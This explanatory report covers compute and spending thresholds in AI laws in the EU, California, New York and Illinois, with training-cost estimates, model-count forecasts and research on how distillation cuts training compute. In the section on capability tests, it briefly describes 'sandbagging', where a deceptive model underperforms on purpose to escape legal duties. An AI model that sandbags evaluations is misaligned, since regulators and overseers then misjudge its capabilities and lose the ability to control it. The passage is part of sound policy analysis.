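# Compute and spending thresholds in AI regulation and how they treat distilled models

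## What are compute and spending thresholds, and what is a distilled model?

Compute and spending thresholds determine which AI developers have special safety duties under the law. A compute threshold is an amount of computation, such as 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and the duties apply to models whose training took more than that. A spending threshold is a sum of money, and the duties apply if training a model, or a developer's AI work as a whole, cost more than that. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have compute thresholds in their AI laws.

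Compute and spending thresholds both assume that models trained with more computation are generally more capable. Distillation, which trains one model on another model's outputs, weakens that assumption because the new model can be very capable after a fairly small training run of its own. Whether a law covers a distilled model depends on which compute or spending the law counts toward its threshold.

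### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of operations that a developer's chips carry out to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, the words and pieces of words into which software splits text. Each token costs about six operations per parameter. Two of these (a multiplication and an addition) go into the model's prediction, and the other four go into working backward through the network to find how each parameter should change. This gives the standard estimate:

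training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek-V3, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024, is a good example because the company published the figures. The model has 671 billion parameters, but its "mixture-of-experts" design uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, and the formula counts only these active parameters. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws. Using all 671 billion parameters by mistake would give about 6 × 10^25 operations, which is eighteen times too many and well above the EU's threshold.

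Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token. Training it on roughly 15 trillion tokens took about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American one. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) noted in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that around 20 models appeared to exceed 10^25 operations at the end of 2024, and no known model exceeded 10^26. That count is now two years old, and training runs have grown since.

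The formula covers a single training run, but a real project uses much more computing. Developers also generate and filter data, train trial versions that they later discard, and sometimes train a separate model to teach the final one. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue that regulators should count nearly all of this, except freely available resources from other parties and work that only reduces risks to society. In 2024, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had recommended counting only end-to-end training, without discarded branches. Casper and colleagues consider this a loophole because a developer could move much of a project into the uncounted activities.

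Statutes only partly specify which computation counts toward a threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) counts the original training run plus "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications," according to the copy in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, and reinforcement learning is training by reward. The EU's AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training.

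### From compute to cost

The cost of computation can be estimated by multiplying the total hours the chips ran by a price per hour. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800, a graphics processing unit (GPU) of the kind used for most AI training, and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour. That comes to $5.576 million, the figure behind many headlines about how cheaply the company had built its model.

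That figure is the cost of renting chips for one training effort, not what DeepSeek paid to buy its chips. It excludes salaries, data, and experiments before the final run. Casper and colleagues point out that it also excludes the cost of training R1, the series of teacher models from which DeepSeek passed reasoning ability into V3. They conclude that the real cost was much greater than $6 million, but they could not say by how much because DeepSeek had not published a cost for R1 at the time.

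The same method gives a rough price for a training run at the 10^26 threshold. Dividing DeepSeek-V3's operations by its chip-hours gives about 1.2 × 10^18 operations per hour. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison compared the model with Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million GPU-hours, and the same division gives nearly the same rate for Llama. Meta trained Llama on Nvidia H100 chips, which have a rated peak of about 990 trillion operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. The observed rate is about 33 percent of that peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. At that utilization, 10^26 operations take about 85 million chip-hours.

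The remaining input is the hourly price, which varied by source in the fall of 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported an index of completed rentals that was well below advertised rates. List prices in Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) were higher still.

| Price of an H100-hour | Basis | Cost of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
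| $2.00 | DeepSeek's assumption for its H800 chips | about $170 million |
| $2.74 | Completed rentals, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | about $233 million |
| $3.26 | Median reserved list price, November 2026 (Sarı) | about $277 million |
| $3.92 | Median on-demand list price, November 2026 (Sarı) | about $333 million |

These estimates are for a well-run job on rented chips, and a lab that reached 40 percent utilization would pay about a sixth less. Newer hardware does not change the cost much yet. Nvidia's B200 is a little more than twice as fast as the H100, but its median on-demand price is $7.99 an hour, so the job would still cost around $300 million at the same utilization.

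This is why 10^26 operations and $100 million correspond to training runs of roughly the same size. The two thresholds appeared together in California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. As Pistillo and Villalobos describe it, the bill covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computation cost more than $100 million. At any price in the table, a run that crossed the compute threshold would also have crossed the cost threshold. The price of an H100-hour would have to fall to about $1.18 before a run of 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million, and Lium, one of the cheaper providers in Sarı's index, lists it at $1.79. Because a model had to cross both thresholds, the cost condition mattered mainly for the future, when falling prices would eventually have released some large runs from the law.

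Casper and colleagues propose instead that crossing either threshold should trigger the duties. Computation and cost usually rise together, but a developer can increase one while limiting the other. Machine-generated data is cheap but takes a lot of computation, while paying people to write data is expensive and uses none. A developer who has to stay under only one threshold can avoid the duties by adjusting the mix of data.

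### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, which is usually larger. The simplest way is to have the teacher answer many questions, often with its reasoning written out, and train the student to produce the same answers. This text is a type of synthetic data, meaning training data that a model generated. The developer can also train the student on the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token before producing one. These carry more information than the text because they include how likely each alternative was, as well as which token the teacher picked. A developer generally needs direct access to the teacher to get the full set of probabilities, while anyone who can use the teacher through a paid service can get text. Either way, the student gains the results of the teacher's training without repeating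 it, so its own training can take few operations relative to its capabilities. New York's legislature wrote a separate spending test for distilled models in 2025 and later repealed it.

### Four kinds of threshold

Compute and spending are two of the four triggers that lawmakers have used, and most laws combine more than one.

| Threshold | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | It measures how many operations went into training a model. | More than 10^26 in California, New York and Illinois; more than 10^25 in the EU |
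| Spending | It measures how much money a developer put into training a model or into AI development. | More than $100 million, together with 10^26 operations, in the vetoed SB 1047 |
| Revenue | It measures how much a developer earns, usually together with its affiliates. | More than $500 million in the preceding calendar year in California and Illinois |
| Capability | It measures what a model can do, as shown by tests. | "High-impact capabilities" in the EU's AI Act |

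The EU's formal criterion is capability, with training compute used as a proxy. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. The European Commission can establish this through benchmarks and other technical tools or by its own decision. As Pistillo and Villalobos explain, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can change that number as algorithms and hardware improve.

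Spending and revenue thresholds are easy to confuse. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a chart by Gluck for the Future of Privacy Forum, lists the $500 million revenue threshold under the heading "Cost Threshold." The difference hardly matters for most large technology firms, but it matters a great deal for a low-revenue lab, which spends heavily on training models and sells little or nothing. Such a lab can be far above a spending threshold and far below a revenue threshold in the same year.

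A law can apply these tests to the model, to the developer, or to both. The AI Act classifies the model and places duties on its provider. California's SB 53 applies tests to both. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained one or started to train one. A frontier developer whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has considerably more duties. Gluck found that New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has the same two tiers, but exempts accredited universities doing academic research and covers only models with some connection to the state. Illinois followed with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor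 JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

Two models can differ by only a little fine-tuning, and Casper and colleagues note that applying the same requirements to each may be redundant. They suggest that policymakers may prefer to regulate developers or whole families of models.

### What the duties are

The obligations that follow are broadly similar across these laws. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists transparency reports, model cards, risk assessments, governance frameworks and incident reporting as common to the rules in California, New York and the EU. The state laws are built around "catastrophic risk." In California and Illinois this means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people,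 or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. The usual frontier-model duties are:

- **Safety framework:** a published document on how the developer tests for catastrophic risk, reduces it and secures its unreleased models. Only large frontier developers owe this in the state laws. In California they must review it every year and publish any material change within 30 days.
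- **Transparency report:** a public statement that accompanies each new frontier model. In California every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date and intended uses, and large ones must add summaries of their risk assessments.
- **Incident reporting:** notice to a state agency when something goes seriously wrong, such as a loss of control that injures someone. Frontier developers of any size have 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Where there is an imminent danger to life, the limit is 24 hours.
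- **Reports on internal use:** summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risk from models that a large developer uses inside the company. In California these go confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services.
- **Disclosure statement:** a registration filing that identifies a large developer and its points of contact. New York and Illinois require one and charge large developers a share of the program's costs.
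- **Honest statements:** a ban on materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk, which in California applies to every frontier developer.
- **Whistleblower protection:** a ban on retaliation against employees who report dangers or violations, found in California and Illinois.
- **Independent audit:** a yearly check by an outside party on whether a large developer complies. Illinois is the only one of the three states to require it.

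The Illinois act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Levi and colleagues note that the framework and audit requirements start a year later. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final text, barred the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other and prohibited payments that depended on the audit's results.

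The European duties depend on the model's systemic risk and have no revenue tier, so a firm with no sales owes them in full if its model qualifies. Pistillo and Villalobos write that a provider must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, collect information on serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity.

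## Why do laws count training compute instead of testing capability?

Most of these laws assign frontier-model duties by counting the arithmetic operations used in training, even though the duties exist because of what a powerful model might do. The main reason is that a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, but can test the model only once it exists. Compute is also easier to measure than capability, and harder to dispute.

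### The case for compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) bases its argument on scaling laws, which are measured relationships between the computation used to train a model and the model's "loss," or how badly it predicts text. More computation lowers the loss fairly predictably, and models with lower loss tend to do better on practical tasks. More capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them or if they pursue goals their developers did not intend. People also rely on them more, which makes their failures more serious.

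Each of these links has exceptions. Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, but some abilities appear suddenly, and on a few tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk."

They still defend counting training compute because it is practical. A developer can calculate the total before training with the standard formula, and has usually already done so to budget for a run that costs millions of dollars. A regulator can then ask for precautions during training, such as protecting the model's parameters from theft.

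Outsiders can also check how much compute a developer used for training. A company that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, without seeing the customer's data or model design. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs at most 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, 10^26 operations would occupy about 10,000 of these chips for a year, and a provider would almost certainly notice use on that scale.

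Compute is also fairly hard to manipulate. A developer who stays under the threshold by using the same methods with less compute will get a weaker model, although distillation is an important exception. Because training compute rises with cost, a high threshold exempts most startups and academic researchers.

Heim and Koessler propose the threshold only as a first filter. They argue that a developer whose model crosses it should have to notify the government, test the model and assess its risks, and that the results should determine which safeguards the model needs. They compare this to ecological risk assessments by the US Environmental Protection Agency, which start by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and move to a more thorough study only if it does.

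The EU's AI Act is close to this design. A provider whose model took more than 10^25 operations to train can still try to show that the model poses no systemic risk. California's SB 53 is less flexible, because it defines a frontier model by the operation count alone.

### Why capability tests make a poor first trigger

Belfield (2024) acknowledges in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that tying regulation to specific capabilities would be more direct. But developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. By then someone may have stolen it or used it to cause harm. A capability threshold would also require developers to test many small models to find out whether the law covered them. With a compute threshold, they can rule out most of these models with one multiplication.

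Test results also depend on how hard the testers try. Fine-tuning, better prompts and access to tools can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, according to estimates that Heim and Koessler cite. Small changes in a question's wording can change the score considerably. A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability, or only that the testers didn't find a way to bring it out.

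This matters more when a low score would free the developer from legal duties. The developer could choose favorable tests, or train the model to do badly on them while keeping the underlying ability. Heim and Koessler also say that a deceptive model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call "sandbagging."

Even honest testers can disagree about what a score means. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined the public record for 62 AI systems, including results from the "time horizon" test published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The test estimates the longest task, in human working time, that a system can complete half the time. METR revised the test, and Costa compared the results for the seven systems that had taken both versions. When one system's time horizon was twice another's on the old version, it was on average about 2.3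 times as long on the new one. Seven systems are a small sample, but a law with a threshold on this test would have to specify the version. It might also have to specify the grader, since Costa cites research in which different AI judges gave the same answers different scores.

One possible compromise is "effective compute," which adjusts the operation count for improvements in algorithms. If a new method trains an equally good model with a quarter of the computation, each of its operations counts as four. But someone has to choose the test for whether two models are equally good, which brings back the same disputes. Heim and Koessler recommend against using effective compute in regulation for now.

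### How the threshold entered law

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, brought the 10^26 threshold into American policy. Companies training a model above it had to notify the federal government, describe how they protected the model's parameters, and share the results of "red-teaming," in which testers try to make a model misbehave or reveal dangerous abilities. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. No known model exceeded the general threshold at the time, so it was aimed at the next generation of models. The order also directed the Secretary of Commerce to update the technical criteria regularly. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the state laws have kept the 10^26 threshold.

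A May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 used something like effective compute. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, it covered any model likely to match the benchmark performance of a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The final bill replaced this with the fixed compute and cost thresholds described above.

It also set a threshold for fine-tuning. A developer who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model. The dollar condition would have made little difference, because 3 × 10^25 operations cost between about $51 million and $100 million at the H100 prices in the table above. The threshold also applied only when the starting model was covered, so a developer who fine-tuned a model trained with just under 10^26 operations could not have met it.

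In his veto message, Governor Newsom questioned whether regulation should depend on cost and computation. The alternative, he wrote, was to "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors." A year later he signed SB 53, which dropped the dollar conditions but kept the compute threshold. Heim and Koessler also want regulators to evaluate actual risks, but after using a compute threshold as a first filter. They differ from Newsom on whether a government can manage without that filter. Evaluating every model's actual risks would require testing capacity that California did not have.

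### Does compute still predict capability?

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued more broadly against thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing," which makes fixed thresholds "shortsighted." Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, and much of a model's ability now comes from techniques that add little or nothing to total training compute.

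Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker pays too little attention to the purpose of thresholds, which can tolerate a good deal of error because they serve as a first filter. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) extends this argument by distinguishing rules that stop companies from deploying certain models from rules that only make companies register them. The first kind needs a careful analysis of costs and benefits, and compute is a poor basis for it. The second can be much rougher, because a mistake would at worst give some company more paperwork than legislators intended.

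That is a good answer for harmless models above the threshold, but not for dangerous models below it, which are exempt and which regulators may never notice. The number of such models depends on how closely capability still follows compute, which two 2026 studies measured.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Compute explained only 32 percent of the variation in scores across all the models, but it accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. This is because the compute used to train the best models grew about 5,000-fold over the period, while algorithmic improvements shared across the field were equivalent to only a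 7.5-fold increase in compute.

Below the frontier, efficiency matters much more. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell by a factor of 50. Mertens and colleagues found that even within a single company, the more efficient models got about 41 times as much performance from each operation as the less efficient ones. If a gap that large existed near the American threshold, a model trained with 2.4 × 10^24 operations could match one trained with 10^26. The first model would be exempt everywhere, including in the EU.

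Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the best score that developers can realistically reach with a given amount of initial training, after fine-tuning and similar improvements. This is more relevant to a first filter. For each of six tests, they used thousands of models to estimate the score that 98 percent of models with similar compute should fall below. They then checked whether newer open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) stayed below the earlier estimates.

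On four tests, the line moved by no more than two percentage points. In mathematics it kept rising, so an old estimate would have understated what newer models could do with the same compute. The results on the four stable tests support using compute as a rough ceiling on what a model can do, at least for tests that depend heavily on knowledge. The support is weaker for reasoning, where methods have improved fastest.

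Exceptions also occur among the largest models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI's Grok 4 was pretrained on more data than any earlier model, but reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements that its competitors had.

Nobody outside the AI companies can say with much confidence how well compute predicts the capability of today's leading models, because the companies have stopped publishing their training compute figures. Costa found no public compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed systems in his sample, including all those released in 2026. Only seven of the 62 systems in the full sample had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. A regulator can demand the figures from developers, but independent researchers cannot.

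### The inference objection

Mertens and colleagues' data mostly predate a change in how companies improve their models. Since late 2024, "reasoning" models have written out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. This takes a lot of inference, the computation used to run a model. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. GPT-4.5, the top model in the final period of Mertens and colleagues' data, was not a reasoning model.

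Training thresholds do not count this computation. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for what it is worth, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

effective compute = training compute + 0.7 × extra inference

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and someone runs it with 10,000 times the usual inference. Those four extra orders of magnitude of inference are worth about 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude of training, so the model would perform roughly like one trained with 10^26.8, or 6 × 10^26, operations, well above the American threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos similarly estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more inference usually replaces about 100 times more training, and that the trade can go considerably further in mathematics and coding.

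Ord points out that many techniques reach a plateau, after which more inference stops helping, and that a model as old as GPT-4 could not make good use of 100,000 times more. But the amount of inference that models could use well was growing quickly even in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much as the company's smallest reasoning model.

The amount of computation each task takes also limits how quickly any harm can spread. If each task takes 100 times more computation, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks. That limit is loosening too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

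Inference compute is hard to include in a threshold because it depends on the user and the task, so the same model might be above the threshold for one user and below it for another. Training compute is a property of the model, and the developer knows it by the time of release. Ord suggests a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models that have had extra training to make use of heavy inference. He admits that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut.

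In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found no obligations tied to inference in the EU's AI Act, the revoked American executive order or Britain's voluntary code. Ansari concludes that training thresholds are still useful for initial screening but cannot govern what happens after training.

For now, the objection applies mainly to smaller models. The leading reasoning models start from very large base models, so their training alone probably puts them over the EU's 10^25 threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, assumes that OpenAI's o1 and o3 are over it, but thinks the smaller o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini are probably under it.

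### How many models will cross the thresholds?

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models, because training runs keep growing. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They first projected that the world's total computation for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one. They assumed that 40 percent of the total would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.

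Next they divided the training share among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90 percent of training compute went into models within a factor of ten of the largest. The largest model's share is uncertain, so they let it vary between about 5 and 50 percent of each year's total. They ran the simulation 1,000 times and counted the models above each threshold.

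| End of year | Models above 10^25 (median and 90% interval) | Models above 10^26 (median and 90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

When Kumar and Manning applied the method to 2020 through 2023, every actual count fell inside the 90 percent interval. This is a weak test because they had used the same years to set the method's parameters. Their medians are also probably too low, since their data include only "notable" models, such as widely used or highly cited ones. But duties will not apply to every model above a threshold, since some will never be available in the jurisdiction.

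Epoch AI's list of known models allows a partial check of the forecast. It has 33 models estimated at 10^25 operations or more, and another 22 that might reach that level. The list runs only to about mid-2025, when the forecast's median path would have been at roughly 34 models. Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26, though Epoch AI labels the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative. The lack of disclosure that Costa describes makes it difficult to get a reliable count for 2026.

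A second forecast gives similar numbers. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Both forecasts extrapolate from Epoch AI's database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

If these forecasts are roughly right, regulators will have to decide whether to move the thresholds, and the right direction isn't obvious. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, because a model of the same capability now takes less compute. But a lower threshold would cover more small firms and academics, and falling chip prices are already bringing them closer to the existing one. Raising the threshold would keep the number of regulated models manageable,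 but would exempt models that legislators had considered worth watching.

Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold, which would cover any new model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. In the median forecast, it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which would make a regulator's workload much easier to plan. But the threshold would rise with the largest training run even if the danger did not. A model with worrying capabilities could be covered one year, while an equally capable model released two years later would be exempt.

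## How much training compute does distillation save?

In the best-measured cases, distillation reduced the compute for the final part of training by a factor of ten or more. It usually saves a much smaller share of a model's total compute, because the student model still needs pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict ordinary text. Very large figures for total savings generally leave out some of the compute, such as the compute used to train the teacher.

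### Three ways to learn from a teacher

To produce each token, a language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. In ordinary training, the target is the token that came next in the data. Distillation replaces that target with information from a teacher model.

When the new target is the teacher's full set of probabilities, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give the loss for one token as:

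loss = −τ² × Σ softmax(teacher's logits / τ) × log softmax(student's logits / τ)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The temperature, τ, controls how much weight the less likely tokens get. Suppose the teacher's logits for three tokens are 4, 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the tokens' probabilities are 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 percent. At a temperature of 2, they are 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 percent, so the student learns more about the alternatives. The factor τ² keeps the training updates similar in size when the temperature changes. Busbridge and colleagues got their best students at a temperature of 1.

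Training on text that the teacher wrote is simpler, because the developer can use it as ordinary training data. PKU ML Agent Group's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a set of lecture slides, calls the tokens in such text "hard" labels and the full probabilities "soft" labels.

With both of these methods, the student usually learns from text it did not write. When it later makes a mistake of its own, it may have seen few examples of how to continue from there, and more mistakes tend to follow. On-policy distillation trains the student on its own attempts instead. The student writes an answer, and the teacher computes how likely it would have been to produce each of the same tokens. The penalty for each token is:

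penalty = log(student's probability / teacher's probability)

If the student gives a token a probability of 50 percent and the teacher gives it 1 percent, the penalty is about 3.9. If the teacher instead gives it 60 percent, the penalty is slightly negative, which works as a small reward.

Reinforcement learning usually provides much less feedback than this, often a single score for a whole answer. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives the example of a student model that wrongly answers "21" to an arithmetic question. Reinforcement learning teaches it that 21 is wrong, but not whether it did the operations in the wrong order or made an arithmetic slip.

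The methods also differ in how much access to the teacher they require:

| Method | Who writes the text | What the developer needs from the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | Usually people or the teacher | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which normally means running the teacher directly |
| Training on the teacher's text | The teacher | Only its answers, which a paid service can supply |
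| On-policy distillation | The student | Probabilities for the tokens the student wrote, which normally means running the teacher directly |

A company that owns the teacher, or can download its parameters, can use all three methods.

### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

Two Chinese developers have compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same starting model. The first comparison appeared in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on the reasoning model it released that January. DeepSeek used two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba base model with 32 billion parameters. It trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on math, coding and science problems. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of more than 5 million answers. DeepSeek trained the other copy without reinforcement learning, using two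 or three passes over 800,000 samples generated with R1.

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test at Alibaba with two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model. Both had already been trained on text from larger Qwen models. Alibaba then trained one copy further with reinforcement learning and the other with on-policy distillation, using only math and coding questions for both.

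| Test (percent correct) | 32B, reinforcement learning | 32B, text from R1 | 8B, reinforcement learning | 8B, on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| MATH-500 (math) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 97.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 52.9 | 60.3 |

Distillation scored higher on every test in both experiments. DeepSeek's comparison doesn't report GPU-hours, but its settings imply an upper limit on the compute used to train the distilled model. No sample was longer than 32,768 tokens, so three passes over the data covered at most 79 billion tokens. By the standard formula, that is at most 1.5 × 10^22 operations, less than a six-thousandth of the American threshold.

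Alibaba did publish GPU-hours: 17,920 for reinforcement learning and 1,800 for on-policy distillation, a tenfold saving. The Qwen report does not specify whether the 1,800 hours include running the teacher. Yang and colleagues also argue that distillation taught the student to solve new problems, while reinforcement learning did not. Their evidence is that the share of AIME problems the student solved at least once in 64 tries rose from 90.0 to 93.3 percent on the 2024 competition, a gain of one problem out of 30.

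The tenfold saving has little effect on how close an 8-billion-parameter model comes to a compute threshold, because pretraining uses far more compute than either method. At the rate of DeepSeek-V3's training run, the 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning are about 2 × 10^22 operations. Pretraining the model on the 36 trillion tokens in Qwen3's dataset takes about 1.7 × 10^24. Reinforcement learning would add a little more than 1 percent to the model's total, and distillation about 0.1 percent. If a law counts all training, the two resulting models are almost equally far from the threshold, although the distilled one is better. The saving would matter much more for a model that used a large share of its training compute for reinforcement learning.

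### Newer results

Later work found even larger savings in the same part of training. Thinking Machines Lab measured gains of 50 to 100 times over reinforcement learning, according to *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a technical blog post. Yecheng Wu, Song Han and Han Cai of Nvidia made on-policy distillation four times as fast by computing the teacher's probabilities in advance, so that the teacher does not have to run during training, according to labindex's summary, *Lightning OPD*. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 69.9 percent on AIME 2024 in 30 GPU-hours, slightly more than Alibaba got with 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. The comparison was not controlled, but a gap of nearly 600 times is hard to explain by differences in setup alone.

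*Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) finds that each update takes slightly more compute in methods with a teacher than in reinforcement learning, because the teacher is a little larger than the second model that reinforcement learning uses. But in a test with a 4-billion-parameter student and an 8-billion-parameter teacher, the paper's own method soon took less time per step than reinforcement learning, because the student had learned the teacher's more concise reasoning and generated less text. The rest of the saving has to come from needing fewer updates.

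In July 2026, SIA-Lab, a joint lab of Tsinghua University and ByteDance, reported a way to transfer the effects of reinforcement learning from a small model to a larger one. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning and recorded how its output probabilities changed. They then trained a stronger 7-billion-parameter model to make the same kind of change, and it improved. Ordinary on-policy distillation from the small model instead lowered the larger model's AIME 2024 score from 56.7 to about 50, close to the small model's 51.3. If the new method works at much larger scales, developers could do the compute-intensive trial and error on a small model and transfer the results to a large one.

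Developers now use distillation in the later stages of training large models, as well as to make small, cheap ones. *Knowledge Distillation*, an online primer, covers this use in recent models, including DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Kimi K3.

### When the teacher's cost counts

None of these comparisons includes the compute that went into training the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, studied whether distillation still pays off when that counts too. With the usual approximations, their formula for the full cost of matching a teacher's probabilities is the sum of three parts:

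- **Training the student:** 6 × student's parameters × student's tokens
- **Running the teacher on the student's text:** 2 × teacher's parameters × student's tokens
- **Training the teacher:** 6 × teacher's parameters × teacher's tokens

Running the teacher takes more compute than training the student whenever the teacher has more than three times as many parameters. A developer can avoid some of this compute by storing the teacher's probabilities and reusing them to train several students.

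Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They fitted an equation that predicts a student's loss from its size, its training data and the teacher's loss, with an error of about 1 percent or less. The teacher's size and training data affected the student's loss only by changing the teacher's loss.

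When the teacher's compute isn't counted, distillation beats ordinary training up to a certain compute budget, which is higher for larger students. Beyond that budget, ordinary training does just as well, because the student has enough data to learn everything a model of its size can. When the developer has to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training always gives a lower loss for the same total compute. Busbridge and colleagues point out that this is to be expected, since otherwise learning from data through a teacher would be better than learning from it directly.

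Distillation can still be worthwhile if the teacher has other uses. Alibaba's large Qwen3 models, for example, were products in their own right and also taught six smaller ones. Most leading companies are probably in a similar position, since they train a large model anyway and then want cheaper versions to sell. Distillation saves them compute, but the saving depends on a large training run that has already happened.

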